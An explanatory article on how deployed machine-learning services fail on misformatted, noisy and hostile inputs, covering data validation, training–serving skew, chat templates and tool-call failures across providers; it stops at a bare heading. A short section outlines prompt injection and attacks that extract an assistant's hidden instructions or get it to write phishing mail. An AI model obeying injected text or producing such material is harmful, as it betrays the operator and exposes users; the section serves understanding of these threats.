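# How deployed models handle misformatted, noisy and hostile inputs

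## What happens between a request and a model's answer

A deployed model is a trained machine-learning model that answers live requests from people or other software. Banks use such models to score loan applications, and many companies use language models, which generate text, in the chat windows on their websites. Developers choose the data they build a model on, but once it is in use, anyone who can reach it decides what it receives. Colleagues send data in formats the developers never planned for. The public sends half-finished forms and misspelled questions. Some users try to trick the model into giving an answer they want, and a few try to take it offline.

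A deployed model relies on other software to receive each request, prepare it, queue it and send back the reply. The model and this software together form the service, and an unexpected input can cause damage in any part of it.

A hypothetical lender's data scientists have built a loan-scoring model, which takes a record of an applicant's details and returns a number of points. The lender approves a loan at 600 points or more. All else equal, each extra 1,000 of stated yearly income adds 2 points, where "stated" means whatever figure is in the record. A separate team runs the application website, which calls the model. The lender also runs a language model assistant that answers any applicant's questions about loans.

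### What the developers assume

The data scientists built the scoring model from old loans. Each loan supplies one example, which consists of features (income, age and so on) and a label (whether the borrower repaid). *Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, uses these terms. The data scientists set some examples aside as test data and use the rest as training data. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the training labels well. Accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right. If 600 points counts as a prediction of repayment, and the model is right about 9,000 of 10,000 test loans, its accuracy is 90%. That figure applies to live requests only to the extent that they resemble the test loans.

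Developers rely on averages like this because they have little else. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, contrasts two functions. One computes tax deductions, and its documentation can cite the section of the tax code it implements and state that income must be positive. The other returns a transcript of an audio file. Nobody can specify exactly which output is correct for every recording, so developers check whether the function works well enough, on average, on some test data. Kästner's imagined transcription start-up runs into the limits of this approach early on. Its models beat the best published accuracy, but customers then send in audio noisier than the research benchmarks.

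The input contract is everything the developers assume about a request, whether or not they wrote it down. It covers which fields a request has, their types and units, how the text is encoded, how long the request may be and what order its parts come in. Programmers call conditions that must hold before a function runs "preconditions". *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?* (2023), a study of machine-learning software libraries, found that the libraries' contracts were largely preconditions and that the main root cause of violations was unacceptable input values. The study concerns programmers calling library functions rather than finished models, but the mistake is much the same.

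Much of the contract usually goes unwritten. *Deploying a Model*, a chapter of Kästner's textbook, compares the range of inputs a model supports to a precondition and shows how hard that range is to define. For example, it may be unclear whether a model that recognises printed text should handle angled text or emojis. Public interfaces tend to document how to call a model and what data types to send, but little else. Researchers have proposed a standard one- or two-page description called a model card, but Kästner's own research found fewer than a dozen flagship examples, and the other documentation that followed the template was often shallow. At the lender, the documentation may list income as a number without saying that it means yearly income, which perhaps only the data scientists know.

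### One request, step by step

When an applicant presses "submit" on the lender's website, the website's software acts as the client, the program that sends the request. It puts the form's contents into a record of named fields and sends the record over the network, typically as JSON, a plain-text format for names and values. At this step, the developers assume that the website and model teams mean the same thing by each field name. If the website puts monthly income in a field called "income" but the model expects annual income, the request still looks valid.

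The service receives the record through its API, the set of calls that outside programs may make. Code at the API parses the record, splitting the text into fields the rest of the program can use, often without checking that every field is present. *Deploying a Model* includes a simplified translation service that looks up two fields, the text and the target language, and passes the results straight to the model. If a caller leaves out the target language, the lookup returns an empty value and the program continues.

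Preprocessing then turns the fields into numbers, since a model can compute only on numbers. It might rescale an age to a value between −1 and 1. A colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels becomes 2,764,800 numbers, three for each pixel. Live data is assumed to go through exactly the same conversion as the training data did, and engineers call a mismatch training–serving skew. A client can easily cause one when the service leaves the conversion to it. For example, if the client sends colour values in the order blue, green, red when the model expects red, green, blue, every number is still valid, but red and blue are swapped throughout the image.

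For the assistant, preprocessing cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Modular's *How does LLM inference work* gives an example using the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5, which splits the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog into ten tokens. The same word can get unrelated numbers depending on its capitalization and spacing. "The" at the start of the sentence is number 976, while "the" in the middle, which is lowercase and has a space before it, is number 290.

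Next, a scheduler groups the request with others, because processors for machine learning do more work per second when they handle several requests in one batch. Finn's *Scheduling in inference engines* describes a simple method for language models that produce their whole output in one pass, which is to collect every request that arrives between two clock ticks and run them together. A scoring model can also work this way. A chat assistant produces one token at a time, and its scheduler can regroup the requests after every token. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces this process through the August 2025 code of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. New requests join a waiting queue. At each step, the scheduler first serves the requests that are already producing text, then admits new ones while its allowance of tokens and memory lasts. By default, it allocates memory in blocks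 of 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks.

All this works best when no request is much larger than the others, but a caller can paste in a very long document. Gordic explains that, without a safeguard, one very long prompt can take up an entire step while other new requests wait. vLLM can cap the number of new tokens that a request gets per step, which spreads the long prompt over several steps and lets other requests run in between.

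The model then computes its answer, mostly through long sequences of multiplications and additions with constants fixed during training. It is built on the assumption that the input resembles the training data, but nothing in the arithmetic enforces this. Unless someone has added a check, a model that scores applicants will return a score for an applicant aged 230.

Postprocessing turns the model's output into something the caller can use. For the loan, ordinary code compares the score with 600 and approves or declines the application. For the assistant, the software turns token numbers back into text and decides when to stop, for instance at a length limit or when a particular string appears. vLLM cuts the reply at the first appearance of such a string, so an applicant whose question leads the model to write it gets an incomplete answer. Postprocessing also assumes that the output will have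 the expected format. *Deploying a Model* describes a step that classifies a language model's replies about the sentiment of a text. It counts a reply as positive if it is "positive" or "1", or if it is longer and has "positive" among its first few words. Taken literally, that rule would also count "not positive" as positive.

### Loud and silent failure

When one of these assumptions is false, the service may raise an error (a loud failure) or return a normal-looking answer that is wrong (a silent failure). Suppose an applicant earns 36,000 a year. If the website sends the text "36k" where the service expects a number, a strict parser rejects the request with an error message. If the website sends the monthly figure, 3,000, the service accepts it. The stated income is then 33,000 too low, which lowers the applicant's score by 66 points, from 640 to 574. The lender declines a good loan, and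 the service logs the request as successful.

Web status codes don't help with this. A server attaches one to every reply, and code 200 means the request succeeded. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studies gateways, which are programs that pass requests on to several companies' language models, and describes silent failures that return code 200 and pass every standard health check. In one case, two processes were serving the same conversation at once. Each read the history, added a turn and wrote the result back, and the second erased what the first had added. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation. Pandey and Singh noticed only because scores dipped in a test they happened to be running of how consistently models behave over long conversations. They argue that silent failures are the most serious kind because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. That reasoning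 is persuasive, but they catalogue only five failures, three of them loud, so we can't tell from their work how common silent failures are.

Zinkevich claims, from experience at Google, that silent failures are more common in machine learning than in other kinds of systems. When a data source goes stale, the model's results worsen slowly and stay reasonable enough that nobody investigates. Google's app store once had a table that went six months without an update, and refreshing it raised the install rate by 2%. Almeida similarly writes on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank that broken features "will not trigger exceptions" even though the predictions are probably garbage.

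Some authors use the term more broadly. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed 22 incidents in a running language-model system and counted a failure as silent if an error signal existed somewhere but never reached a human in a form they could act on. It found at least 28 such failures, since some incidents contained several, and new ones kept appearing at a roughly constant rate as the defences grew. Better alerts could bring failures of this kind to someone's attention. The lender's monthly income is a harder case, because no part of the service produced an error signal.

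### Who sends the request

Robust Intelligence, a company that sold software for testing AI models, published the blog post *Is your AI model ready for production?* in May 2021. The post lists shortcomings of judging a model by summary metrics such as accuracy. One is that doing so assumes the model "will always be queried in a certain, predictable way". The post names three groups who will break this assumption: engineers on other teams who send data in a format the data scientists never anticipated, outside users who exploit the model for their own benefit, and users who try to make the system fail or crash. It cites what the company had seen with its customers but gives no data, and it ends with a pitch for the company's testing product. The list is reasonable as an account of what can happen, but the post doesn't show how often these things happen.

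The lender can expect misformatted, noisy and adversarial input. Its website team may send misformatted input, which breaks the input contract without intent to harm. The data scientists can ask these colleagues to fix their code, but colleagues can still send incorrect records. Ordinary applicants send noisy input, which has the right format but content that is misspelled, incomplete or partly irrelevant. An applicant may skip a question, or tell the assistant a long story about a landlord before asking about interest rates. Applicants want the service to work but don't know about the input contract. Adversarial input comes from someone who designs a request to get a result the lender does not want to give.

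These labels describe senders, but the service receives only what they send. For example, an applicant with 590 points and a yearly income of 40,000 would gain 10 points and get the loan if the form listed 45,000 instead. The model receives the same 45,000 whether the applicant lied, the applicant counted a bonus that will never come, or the website added a partner's income by mistake.

### Attacks on answers and attacks on availability

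NIST, the US government's standards agency, publishes a standard taxonomy of deliberate attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the taxonomy, sorts these attacks first by the attacker's goal. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system perform badly at its intended job and produce the output the attacker wants, as when an applicant words a form to get an undeserved approval. In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the service, for example by flooding the assistant with messages that each take minutes to process. An availability attack may also aim to run up the operator's bill.

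The taxonomy lists two further attacker goals. Privacy compromise means extracting restricted information, such as records from the training data or the assistant's hidden instructions. Misuse enablement, which applies to models that generate content, means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the model may produce. For example, an applicant might persuade the lender's assistant to write a phishing email, which would not affect the lender's loan decisions.

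Many of these attacks need only the ability to send requests and see the responses, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access and every applicant has. Language models have an added weakness because they receive instructions and data through the same channel. The lender's instructions to its assistant and the applicant's message arrive as one run of tokens, so an applicant can write a message that looks like more instructions. Prompt injection is the placing of text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. The text can also be in a document that the assistant opens for someone else.

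The NIST taxonomy and the 2021 blog post are not fully independent sources. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson were at Robust Intelligence when they co-wrote the taxonomy's 2023 edition with Vassilev. The taxonomy is narrower than the complaint in the post. It excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and it leaves attacks on the underlying computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity. It therefore doesn't cover the website team's monthly income figure, even though the applicant loses 66 points and is turned down.

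## Records that other teams send in the wrong format

The website team's monthly income figure breaks the input contract without causing an error. Many other mistakes by colleagues are easier to catch because software can check the form of a record automatically. The mistakes that get through tend to leave the form intact but change what a value means. *Jenga*, a 2021 framework for studying how data errors affect predictions, lists bugs in preprocessing code and unexpected changes to outside data sources as two common causes of these errors.

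### From missing fields to wrong meanings

If the website team renames the field "income" to "gross_income", the scoring service won't find the "income" field it needs. A check that every required field is present would raise an error. Without one, the outcome depends on the preprocessing code. Some models can't handle missing values, so developers commonly fill them with a default. *Deequ: Data Quality Validation for Machine Learning Pipelines* warns that a poorly chosen default can change predictions unexpectedly. If the lender's code fills in −1, an applicant who earns 48,000 a year loses about 96 points, as if they had no income.

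A value of the wrong type is almost as easy to catch, as long as the software doesn't convert it too readily. If the website sends "48000" as text, converting it to a number is harmless. But many Germans write forty-eight thousand as "48.000", and a converter that follows English conventions turns that into 48. Because 48 is a valid number, a type check won't catch the error, and the applicant again loses about 96 points.

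Preprocessing replaces each value in a categorical field, such as an applicant's type of employment, with a code fixed during training. A value that never appeared in the training data has no code, so some programs raise an error, while others put it in a catch-all group and carry on. A change in spelling or capitalization has the same effect, because an ordinary text comparison treats "Self-employed" and "self-employed" as different values. *Auto-Validate* (Song and He, 2021) describes a data feed whose language codes changed from "en-us" to "en-US" without notice. Developers can list the permitted values, but someone must update the list whenever a real new category appears.

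The hardest mistakes to catch are values that have the right type and look plausible but mean something else. An income may be in the wrong currency. A time sent without its time zone can move a late-evening application to the next day. A birth date of 1 January 1900 may be a placeholder for "unknown", but the model will score the applicant as very old.

The lender's website makes this kind of error when it sends monthly income instead of annual income. For an applicant who earns 48,000 a year and should score 660, it sends 4,000, which passes both a type check and a range check of 0 to 1,000,000. Stated income is then 44,000 too low, so the score falls by 88 points, to 572.

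Tightening the range doesn't solve this. A minimum of 5,000 would stop the record, but it would also stop a student who really earns 4,500 a year, and it would let through the 6,000 sent for someone who earns 72,000. The mistake also takes more points from people who earn more. An applicant on 24,000 loses 44 points and one on 96,000 loses 176, so they end up 12 points apart instead of 144.

A better fix is to send the meaning along with the number. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a widely read account of maintenance problems at Google, criticizes machine-learning systems for too often passing rich information as bare integers and decimals. If the website had to send an amount, a currency and a period, the service could reject or convert a monthly figure. Even renaming the field "yearly_income" would help, because whoever writes the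 calling code would see the name.

### What common software catches by itself

Robust Intelligence, the testing company that in a 2021 post blamed engineers on other teams for unexpected formats, also describes in an undated blog post how it tried malformed records on popular machine-learning software. It used a standard practice dataset about Titanic passengers, in which the task is to use 16 features, including age, to predict who survived. The training data covered 891 passengers and the test data another 418. The company built models with six free libraries (scikit-learn, CatBoost, LightGBM, XGBoost, TensorFlow and PyTorch) and with two cloud services that build models automatically, Google AutoML and DataRobot.

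Every model coped with the simplest problems, treating 1 and 1.0 as the same number, handling large integers correctly and treating empty text as a missing value. None raised an error for a category absent from the training data. None warned about an unknown feature or an age of 1,000, and none treated words that differed only in capitalisation as the same value.

The software handled other inputs inconsistently. CatBoost, scikit-learn and the cloud services accepted a number written as text, but some of the other libraries did not. Most models accepted a missing value even in a column that had none during training, though Google AutoML was better at raising an error. When a feature was absent, all the models built with the free libraries gave a warning, but some of the cloud models didn't. A team could therefore stop being alerted to some of these problems just by switching libraries.

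Robust Intelligence had a commercial interest in these results. It ran the tests with its own product, RIME, and the post ends by recommending RIME as the solution. It also decided what counted as a pass and wrote the preprocessing for the six libraries. That preprocessing turned categories into number codes and missing values into −1, and a different approach might have produced better results. The post doesn't measure harm, because it doesn't report how far the bad inputs moved the predictions.

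The main finding is still believable, because a general-purpose library has no rule about how old a passenger can be, and someone who knows the data has to write one. The company similarly says that an unfamiliar category in a field for months almost certainly means corrupted data, while in other applications new categories appear all the time and the model handles them well.

### The same feature computed in two ways

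A service can also receive wrong values even when every outside caller follows the contract. One cause is training–serving skew, which often arises because different code computes a feature for training and for live use. For example, the lender's data scientists might calculate each past applicant's debt by adding up loans in the lender's database, while the live service gets a total from a credit agency that also counts credit cards. Both numbers go into a field called "debt" and fit the same schema, so a schema check would miss the difference.

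*Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) describes two standard remedies. One is to run the same feature code in training and in live use. The other is a point-in-time join, which matches each training example with the values that were available at the moment of the prediction. Without this join, an old loan application might appear in the training data alongside payments that the borrower missed a year later. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) calls this future leakage and explains that the model learns to rely on information it will never have in live use, and its test results look better than they should. Neither remedy deals with staleness, because a live value can come from the right code and still be hours out of date.

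Skew remains a problem even at companies with large engineering teams. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *USDB*, describe how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, stores the viewing histories that its recommendation models use. They report that models often improve significantly on stored data but then do worse in live trials. A main cause is that the history used in training differs from the one the model received when it made its recommendation.

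Late data explains much of the difference. For example, a user finishes a video at 10:00, the model makes a recommendation at 10:15, and the record of the video arrives at 10:30. A training program that selects all events before 10:15 will include the video, although the live model had no record of it at that time. Saving a full copy of the input with every prediction would prevent this, but ByteDance found it too expensive because the histories its models read grew from 50 actions in 2023 to 100,000 in 2025. It now saves only the most recent part of each history, with a version number that marks which records had arrived by the time of the prediction, and rebuilds the rest later.

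The lender's records are tiny by comparison, so the lender could save every record exactly as the model received it and train on those. That removes the skew but preserves any mistake the caller made.

### Colleagues who change data or use a model unannounced

Correcting a long-standing format error can break a model that has been retrained on the faulty data. Suppose the website has sent monthly income for so long that the data scientists have retrained the model on monthly figures. Each 1,000 of monthly income now adds 24 points, and the scores are right again. Then the website team notices its error and starts sending yearly income. The applicant who earns 48,000 a year gains 1,056 points, and the lender approves almost everyone.

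Sculley and colleagues warn that when one team's model depends on a data source another team owns, the owners can change the source at any time. Even an improvement can do damage if the model has adapted to the old errors. They suggest freezing a copy of the source and switching to a new version only after checking it, though the frozen copy may go stale and someone has to maintain several versions.

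Deleting data can be just as harmful. In another of their examples, a company changes its product numbering but keeps both the old and new numbers as features in its model. A year later, someone removes the code that fills in the old numbers, not realising that the model still relies on them for some products. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model without each feature in turn, and dropping the features that add little.

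A team can also come to depend on a model's predictions without the model's owners knowing, by calling the model directly or reading its output from a log. Such teams are called undeclared consumers. At the lender, the marketing department might find the loan scores in a log and offer credit cards to everyone above 600. If the data scientists later change the scale so that 700 is the pass mark, they will update the loan software but not the marketing department's filter, because they don't know it exists. Sculley and colleagues attribute such arrangements to convenience and deadline pressure, which lead engineers to use the nearest available signal unless something stops them.

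An undeclared consumer that calls the scoring service directly can also send misformatted input, since nobody has explained the service's input requirements to the team that runs it. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions. If the lender gives every calling team its own key, the data scientists know whom to warn before a change and can check each team's data separately. The paper draws on long experience at Google but does not report how often undeclared consumers cause failures.

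### Checking data against a schema

A schema lets a team enforce much of the input contract automatically. The lender's schema might require "income" to be a number between 0 and 1,000,000 and "employment" to be one of six words. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Google built to do this. Google offers a version to other developers as TensorFlow Data Validation.

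Writing a schema by hand for hundreds of fields would take too long, so the software scans existing data and proposes one. Engineers then add what they know and loosen rules that are too strict. The software checks each new batch of data against the revised schema. If a field is missing or contains a word the schema doesn't allow, the software alerts an engineer, who decides whether the data is wrong or the schema is out of date.

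The system also compares training data with serving data, which can reveal a mismatch even when both fit the schema. If the same loan application appears in both, software can compare the two records field by field, and the two versions of "debt" would show up. Where records can't be paired, it can compare distributions, such as the share of applicants in each income band.

Engineers can also use the schema to generate artificial records and run the model's code on them, a form of fuzzing. Suppose the lender's preprocessing takes the logarithm of income. The schema allows an income of 0, which has no logarithm, and the data scientists may never have tried one. A generated record with an income of 0 would make the code fail during testing, before a real applicant's record did. The engineers could then change the code or the schema so that the two agree. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) object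 in *PrismaDV* that many companies can't run their code repeatedly like this because it has side effects, such as emailing customers. A scoring model that only returns a number doesn't have this problem.

Zinkevich and colleagues report that hundreds of product teams at Google used the system to check several petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data a day, and that it caught errors earlier, improved models through better data and saved engineers hours of debugging. They are describing their own tool, but its wide use suggests that Google's teams found it worth keeping.

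The proposed schema needs human review. Song and He tested these tools on data from Microsoft and found that, without review, TensorFlow Data Validation raised false alarms on more than 90% of text columns and Amazon's equivalent, Deequ, on more than 20%. For one column of dates from March 2019, TensorFlow Data Validation proposed a rule that allowed only the dates already in the column, so 1 April would have set off an alarm. Song and He's alternative searches for similar columns elsewhere in the company's data and infers a general pattern, such as three letters followed by two digits and then four digits. This works better on machine-generated text, which made up about two-thirds of the text columns in their sample, than on names or other natural language.

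### Meta's case for comparing whole days

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) argues that schema checks are "necessary but not sufficient". Meta already had them, and corrupted data still got through. Its models can have tens of thousands of features, and on almost any day a bug has broken a few. Often this doesn't affect the predictions, so engineers needed to know when the damage was large enough to matter.

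Meta first tried monitoring completeness, the share of records in which a feature has a value. If a feature's completeness fell by more than 30%, the engineer on duty got an alert. So many alerts were false alarms that engineers silenced them. Some spent months adjusting the threshold, but the best setting varied from one dataset to another, and eventually they abandoned the method.

Shankar and colleagues then developed GATE, which compares summaries of whole days. For every feature, it calculates six statistics each day: completeness, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share taken by the most common value, and a measure of how far the distribution has moved since the day before. It then expresses each statistic as a z-score:

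z = (today's value − average over the past seven days) ÷ standard deviation over those seven days

A z-score of 3 means today's figure is three standard deviations above the recent average. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps a feature that always fluctuates from setting off constant alarms.

Next, GATE groups features that tend to move together and averages the sizes of their z-scores. Meta might have separate features for whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds, and without grouping, a single bug could set off an alert for each. The group averages form a row of numbers for each day. GATE measures the distance between today's row and the rows for the most similar earlier days without known failures, and raises an alert if the average distance is too large. This lets it match a quiet Sunday with previous Sundays instead of just comparing it with the day before.

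Whether a daily summary would reveal the lender's mistake depends on how many applications are affected. Suppose the mean stated annual income over the past week was 40,000, and the daily means had a standard deviation of 1,000. If the whole website switches to monthly figures, today's mean drops to about 3,333, for a z-score of roughly −37. If only one partner site makes the mistake, and it supplies 5% of applications, the mean falls to about 38,167. That gives a z-score of −1.8, which could easily occur on an ordinary day. The lender would do better to calculate the summary separately for each caller, which it can do if each has its own key.

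Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram systems that predict whether someone will click on a recommendation. Each dataset covered about a month in summer 2022 and had at least 20,000 features. They set each method to catch 90% of the days that led to real performance problems and then measured precision, the share of alerts that were correct. Compared with an earlier method that also matched similar days, GATE's precision was 2.9 times as high on one system and 1.3 times as high on the other, an average of 2.1.

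This gain is useful, but it is based on very few failures. Depending on the definition, 17% to 33% of days in the first dataset, or about five to ten days, counted as failures. In the second, around half the days did, and the older method scored slightly better when Shankar and colleagues averaged precision over all possible alert thresholds. GATE also needs about a week of data before its alerts are useful. Its summaries did help in one real investigation, where engineers had spent several days looking for the cause of a drop in performance. The most unusual group of features was mostly related to audio, which pointed to a sound bug.

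GATE is meant to stop Meta from retraining a model on corrupted data. Suppose a new version of the Facebook app breaks the sound, and the model that ranks posts learns from that day's faulty audio features. When engineers fix the sound, the model is wrong again, because it has adapted to the fault. The usual test before release won't catch this, since the test data comes from the same day. Blocking the retraining prevents the second error, but it doesn't correct the answers the existing model already gave during the day. If the lender relied on a summary calculated at midnight, it would find the fault too late to help an applicant it had turned down that morning.

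### Checks written by language models

Much recent work uses language models to produce data checks that engineers don't have time to write. *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) uses a model to propose rules for a table and turn them into ordinary code, which then checks the data without querying the model about every cell. On ten test datasets, the method's F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of errors found), ranged from 0.59 to 1.00. It beat seven or more other methods on nine of the ten. Simple statistical rules, such as flagging values far from the average, scored close to zero on most of the datasets.

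PrismaDV also has the language model read the program that will use the data. Chen and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an imaginary travel company, whose program emails a discount to customers with completed bookings and crashes if a completed booking has no email address. This rule is clear from the code but can't be learned from a sample of past data. A check that Deequ derived from the sample also rejects the country code "GER", which the program can handle. PrismaDV finds the columns that a program uses, works out what the code requires of them, writes checks for those requirements and discards any check that won't run.

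To test it, Chen and colleagues paired each of 60 short programs written by a language model with 25 deliberately corrupted batches of data. Every batch contained errors, but in 827 cases the program could tolerate them, so the check should let the data through. In the other 673, the errors were harmful and the check should stop the data.

| Method | False alarms in 827 safe cases | Misses in 673 harmful cases |
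|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| GPT-5, given two worked examples | 636 (77%) | 59 (9%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 (33%) | 140 (21%) |

Chen and colleagues rank PrismaDV with GPT-5 first, with an F1 score of 77.4%, but they define success as letting safe data through. Their reported recall of 86.6% is the share of safe cases that passed, 715 in all. If success means catching harmful data, the same counts give PrismaDV with GPT-5 an F1 score of about 64%, no better than GPT-5 with two examples. PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash then ranks first, at about 72%.

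Reading the code clearly reduces false alarms, which matters a lot if engineers would otherwise silence the alerts, as they did at Meta. But with GPT-5, it also meant missing almost half of the harmful cases. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer harmful cases.

Engineers can also correct the checks before using them. In *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026), a demonstration of PrismaDV, the system displays each check and whether the data passes it, and links each check to the code behind it. At the lender, such a tool might find a variable called "yearly_income" and propose an alert for any batch whose average income is below 15,000. That would catch the website's switch to monthly figures. It couldn't determine whether a single applicant's stated income of 4,000 was monthly or yearly, since some people do earn that little in a year.

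## Messages assembled in a format the language model was not trained on

The lender's assistant can receive misformatted input, even though a language model will continue any text. Developers train a chat model on conversations laid out in one exact way, and its replies can get much worse when the layout changes. That layout is part of the input contract, which also covers how to describe tools to the model, how to label its earlier tool calls and which settings to use when picking each token. Applicants may misspell words, but software assembles the model's full input, so these failures come from engineers and the programs they connect.

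### From a list of messages to one string

The lender's website sends the assistant a list of messages, each with a role and content. The system role holds the lender's instructions, the user role holds the applicant's words, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. The service then applies a chat template, a rule that turns the list into a single string of text and markers in the exact format used in the model's training.

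*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the most widely used template, ChatML. For one instruction and one question, it works like this:

| Message list | String after the template |
|---|---|
| Role: system. Content: "Answer questions about loans." | start marker, "system", line break, "Answer questions about loans.", end marker |
| Role: user. Content: "What is your lowest rate?" | start marker, "user", line break, "What is your lowest rate?", end marker |
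| (no message) | start marker, "assistant", line break |

The last row opens the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation is a reply. Without that row, the string ends after the question, and the model may not start a proper reply.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) notes that templates from different model families use entirely different tokens for the same role. Some templates also add text. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the template for the Dream models inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant", while the one for the LLaDA models inserts nothing. A team that swaps one model for the other can therefore change the instructions without editing any messages.

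According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), differences from the training format as small as a missing line break or a trailing space can significantly degrade a model in live use, though the report gives no figures. Laguna's developers compare the template's output with the stored training text after every generation step, and the two must match exactly.

The lender can also give the assistant tools, such as a function that looks up today's interest rate. The request then defines each tool's name and arguments, and the template puts these definitions into the string. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, structured text that names a function and gives its arguments. Other software runs the function and adds the call and its result to the history, with an identifier that links the two.

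Sampling settings, such as temperature and top-p, are not part of the string. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the service normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of p. A model that works well at the values its makers recommend may do worse at others.

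### Kimi K2 on its maker's service and on vLLM

Moonshot AI lets anyone download and run its language model Kimi K2. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the vLLM blog, describes how a developer ran the model on vLLM, a program for serving language models, and sent it the 4,000 requests in Moonshot's test. The model made 218 valid tool calls, compared with about 1,290 on each of Moonshot's two services.

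| Service | Tool calls attempted | Invalid | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot AI Turbo | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 |
| vLLM before the fixes | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM after the fixes | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

Most of the missing calls failed silently. On vLLM, 3,705 requests ended with the normal signal that the model had finished its reply, about 1,000 more than on Moonshot's services.

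The main cause was that the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's template adds this marker only if the parameter add_generation_prompt is true. For security, vLLM passes on only the parameters that the template function lists by name. Kimi's function accepted add_generation_prompt through a catch-all for extra parameters, so vLLM dropped it without an error. The prompt then ended right after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.

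The developer found the problem by applying the template separately and sending the finished string to a lower-level vLLM interface. This resolved most of the failures, so the fault lay in how vLLM used the template. Moonshot then changed its files to list the parameter by name.

Empty message content caused a subtler error. Some tool calls in the history came with no other text, so their content was an empty string. vLLM automatically converted that string into a list containing one empty text item. Kimi's template expected a string, so it inserted the list's code, `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`, into the prompt when it should have inserted nothing. Moonshot rewrote the template to handle both strings and lists.

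vLLM also threw away some usable tool calls because of their identifiers. Kimi's documentation requires the form "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2". vLLM's parser looked for the tool's name after the full stop, found no full stop and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model can copy the style of identifiers in the history, which may come from another system. At the lender, this could happen if Kimi K2 took over a conversation that a different model had started. Moonshot's service renames old identifiers before the model reads them, and its engineers advised other services to do the same.

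The post's table lists 1,007 valid calls after the fixes, while its text gives 971. The post doesn't explain the difference, but both figures are more than four times the original 218. The model now attempted slightly more calls than it did on Moonshot's services, but about a quarter of its attempts were invalid.

### Constrained decoding

The developer found that some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer. For example, the model might call an image generator that appeared only in the history. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding to allow only tokens that keep the output valid. vLLM lacked this component at the time.

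Suppose the lender's request offers two tools, "get_rate" and "get_balance". When the model starts writing a tool name, the software rules out every token that doesn't begin one of these names. After "get_", it allows only tokens that lead to "rate" or "balance", even if another token has a higher probability. The same method can enforce a schema for the arguments, for example by allowing only digits where the schema requires a whole number.

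This guarantees only a valid form. The model could still look up the loan balance when the applicant asked for the rate. Restricting tool names also wouldn't have restored the 1,000 or so missing calls, because the model never began them.

### The same model from different providers

When a company releases a model for download, many providers may offer it over the internet, each with its own software. OpenAI released such a model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In OpenAI's guide for these providers, *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, Kundel (2025) warns that they must convert every request to harmony, the format used in training. If they don't, the model will, at a minimum, make worse tool calls.

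The guide also requires providers to return the model's reasoning. These models write out their reasoning before they answer and can call a tool partway through. The caller must then send the reasoning back with the tool's result, or the model has to continue without it. Some providers called the field for this text "reasoning" and others "reasoning_content", so a program written for one provider could easily lose the reasoning when used with another.

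Kundel offers a quick test of a provider's setup using requests that require tool calls. A correct setup should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% both when a task counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds and when every attempt must succeed. Because the test catches only major faults, Kundel also recommends running full benchmarks and comparing the scores with OpenAI's.

Such comparisons soon revealed large differences between providers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the larger gpt-oss model 32 times per provider on a 2025 mathematics competition. Six providers had a median score of 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

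Azure scored low because it ran an old version of vLLM that ignored the testers' request for high reasoning effort and used medium effort instead. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to 93.3%. Amazon's was 80.0% in the updated results of 20 August, and Willison had found no explanation for it. CompactifAI's result is probably explained by the heavy compression of the models it sells.

An official template can be faulty too. In an undated post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, a user reports that the template for the smaller gpt-oss model includes a channel for tool calls even when the request contains no tools. Removing that channel raised the score on one set of simple Python tasks from 1.8% to 36.6%. The faulty template did better on only one of the seven tests, scoring 99.9% against 93.8%. The model passed that test by not attempting a call, so it could score well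 while doing almost nothing. These are one user's measurements, but only the template changed between runs.

### Vendor verification

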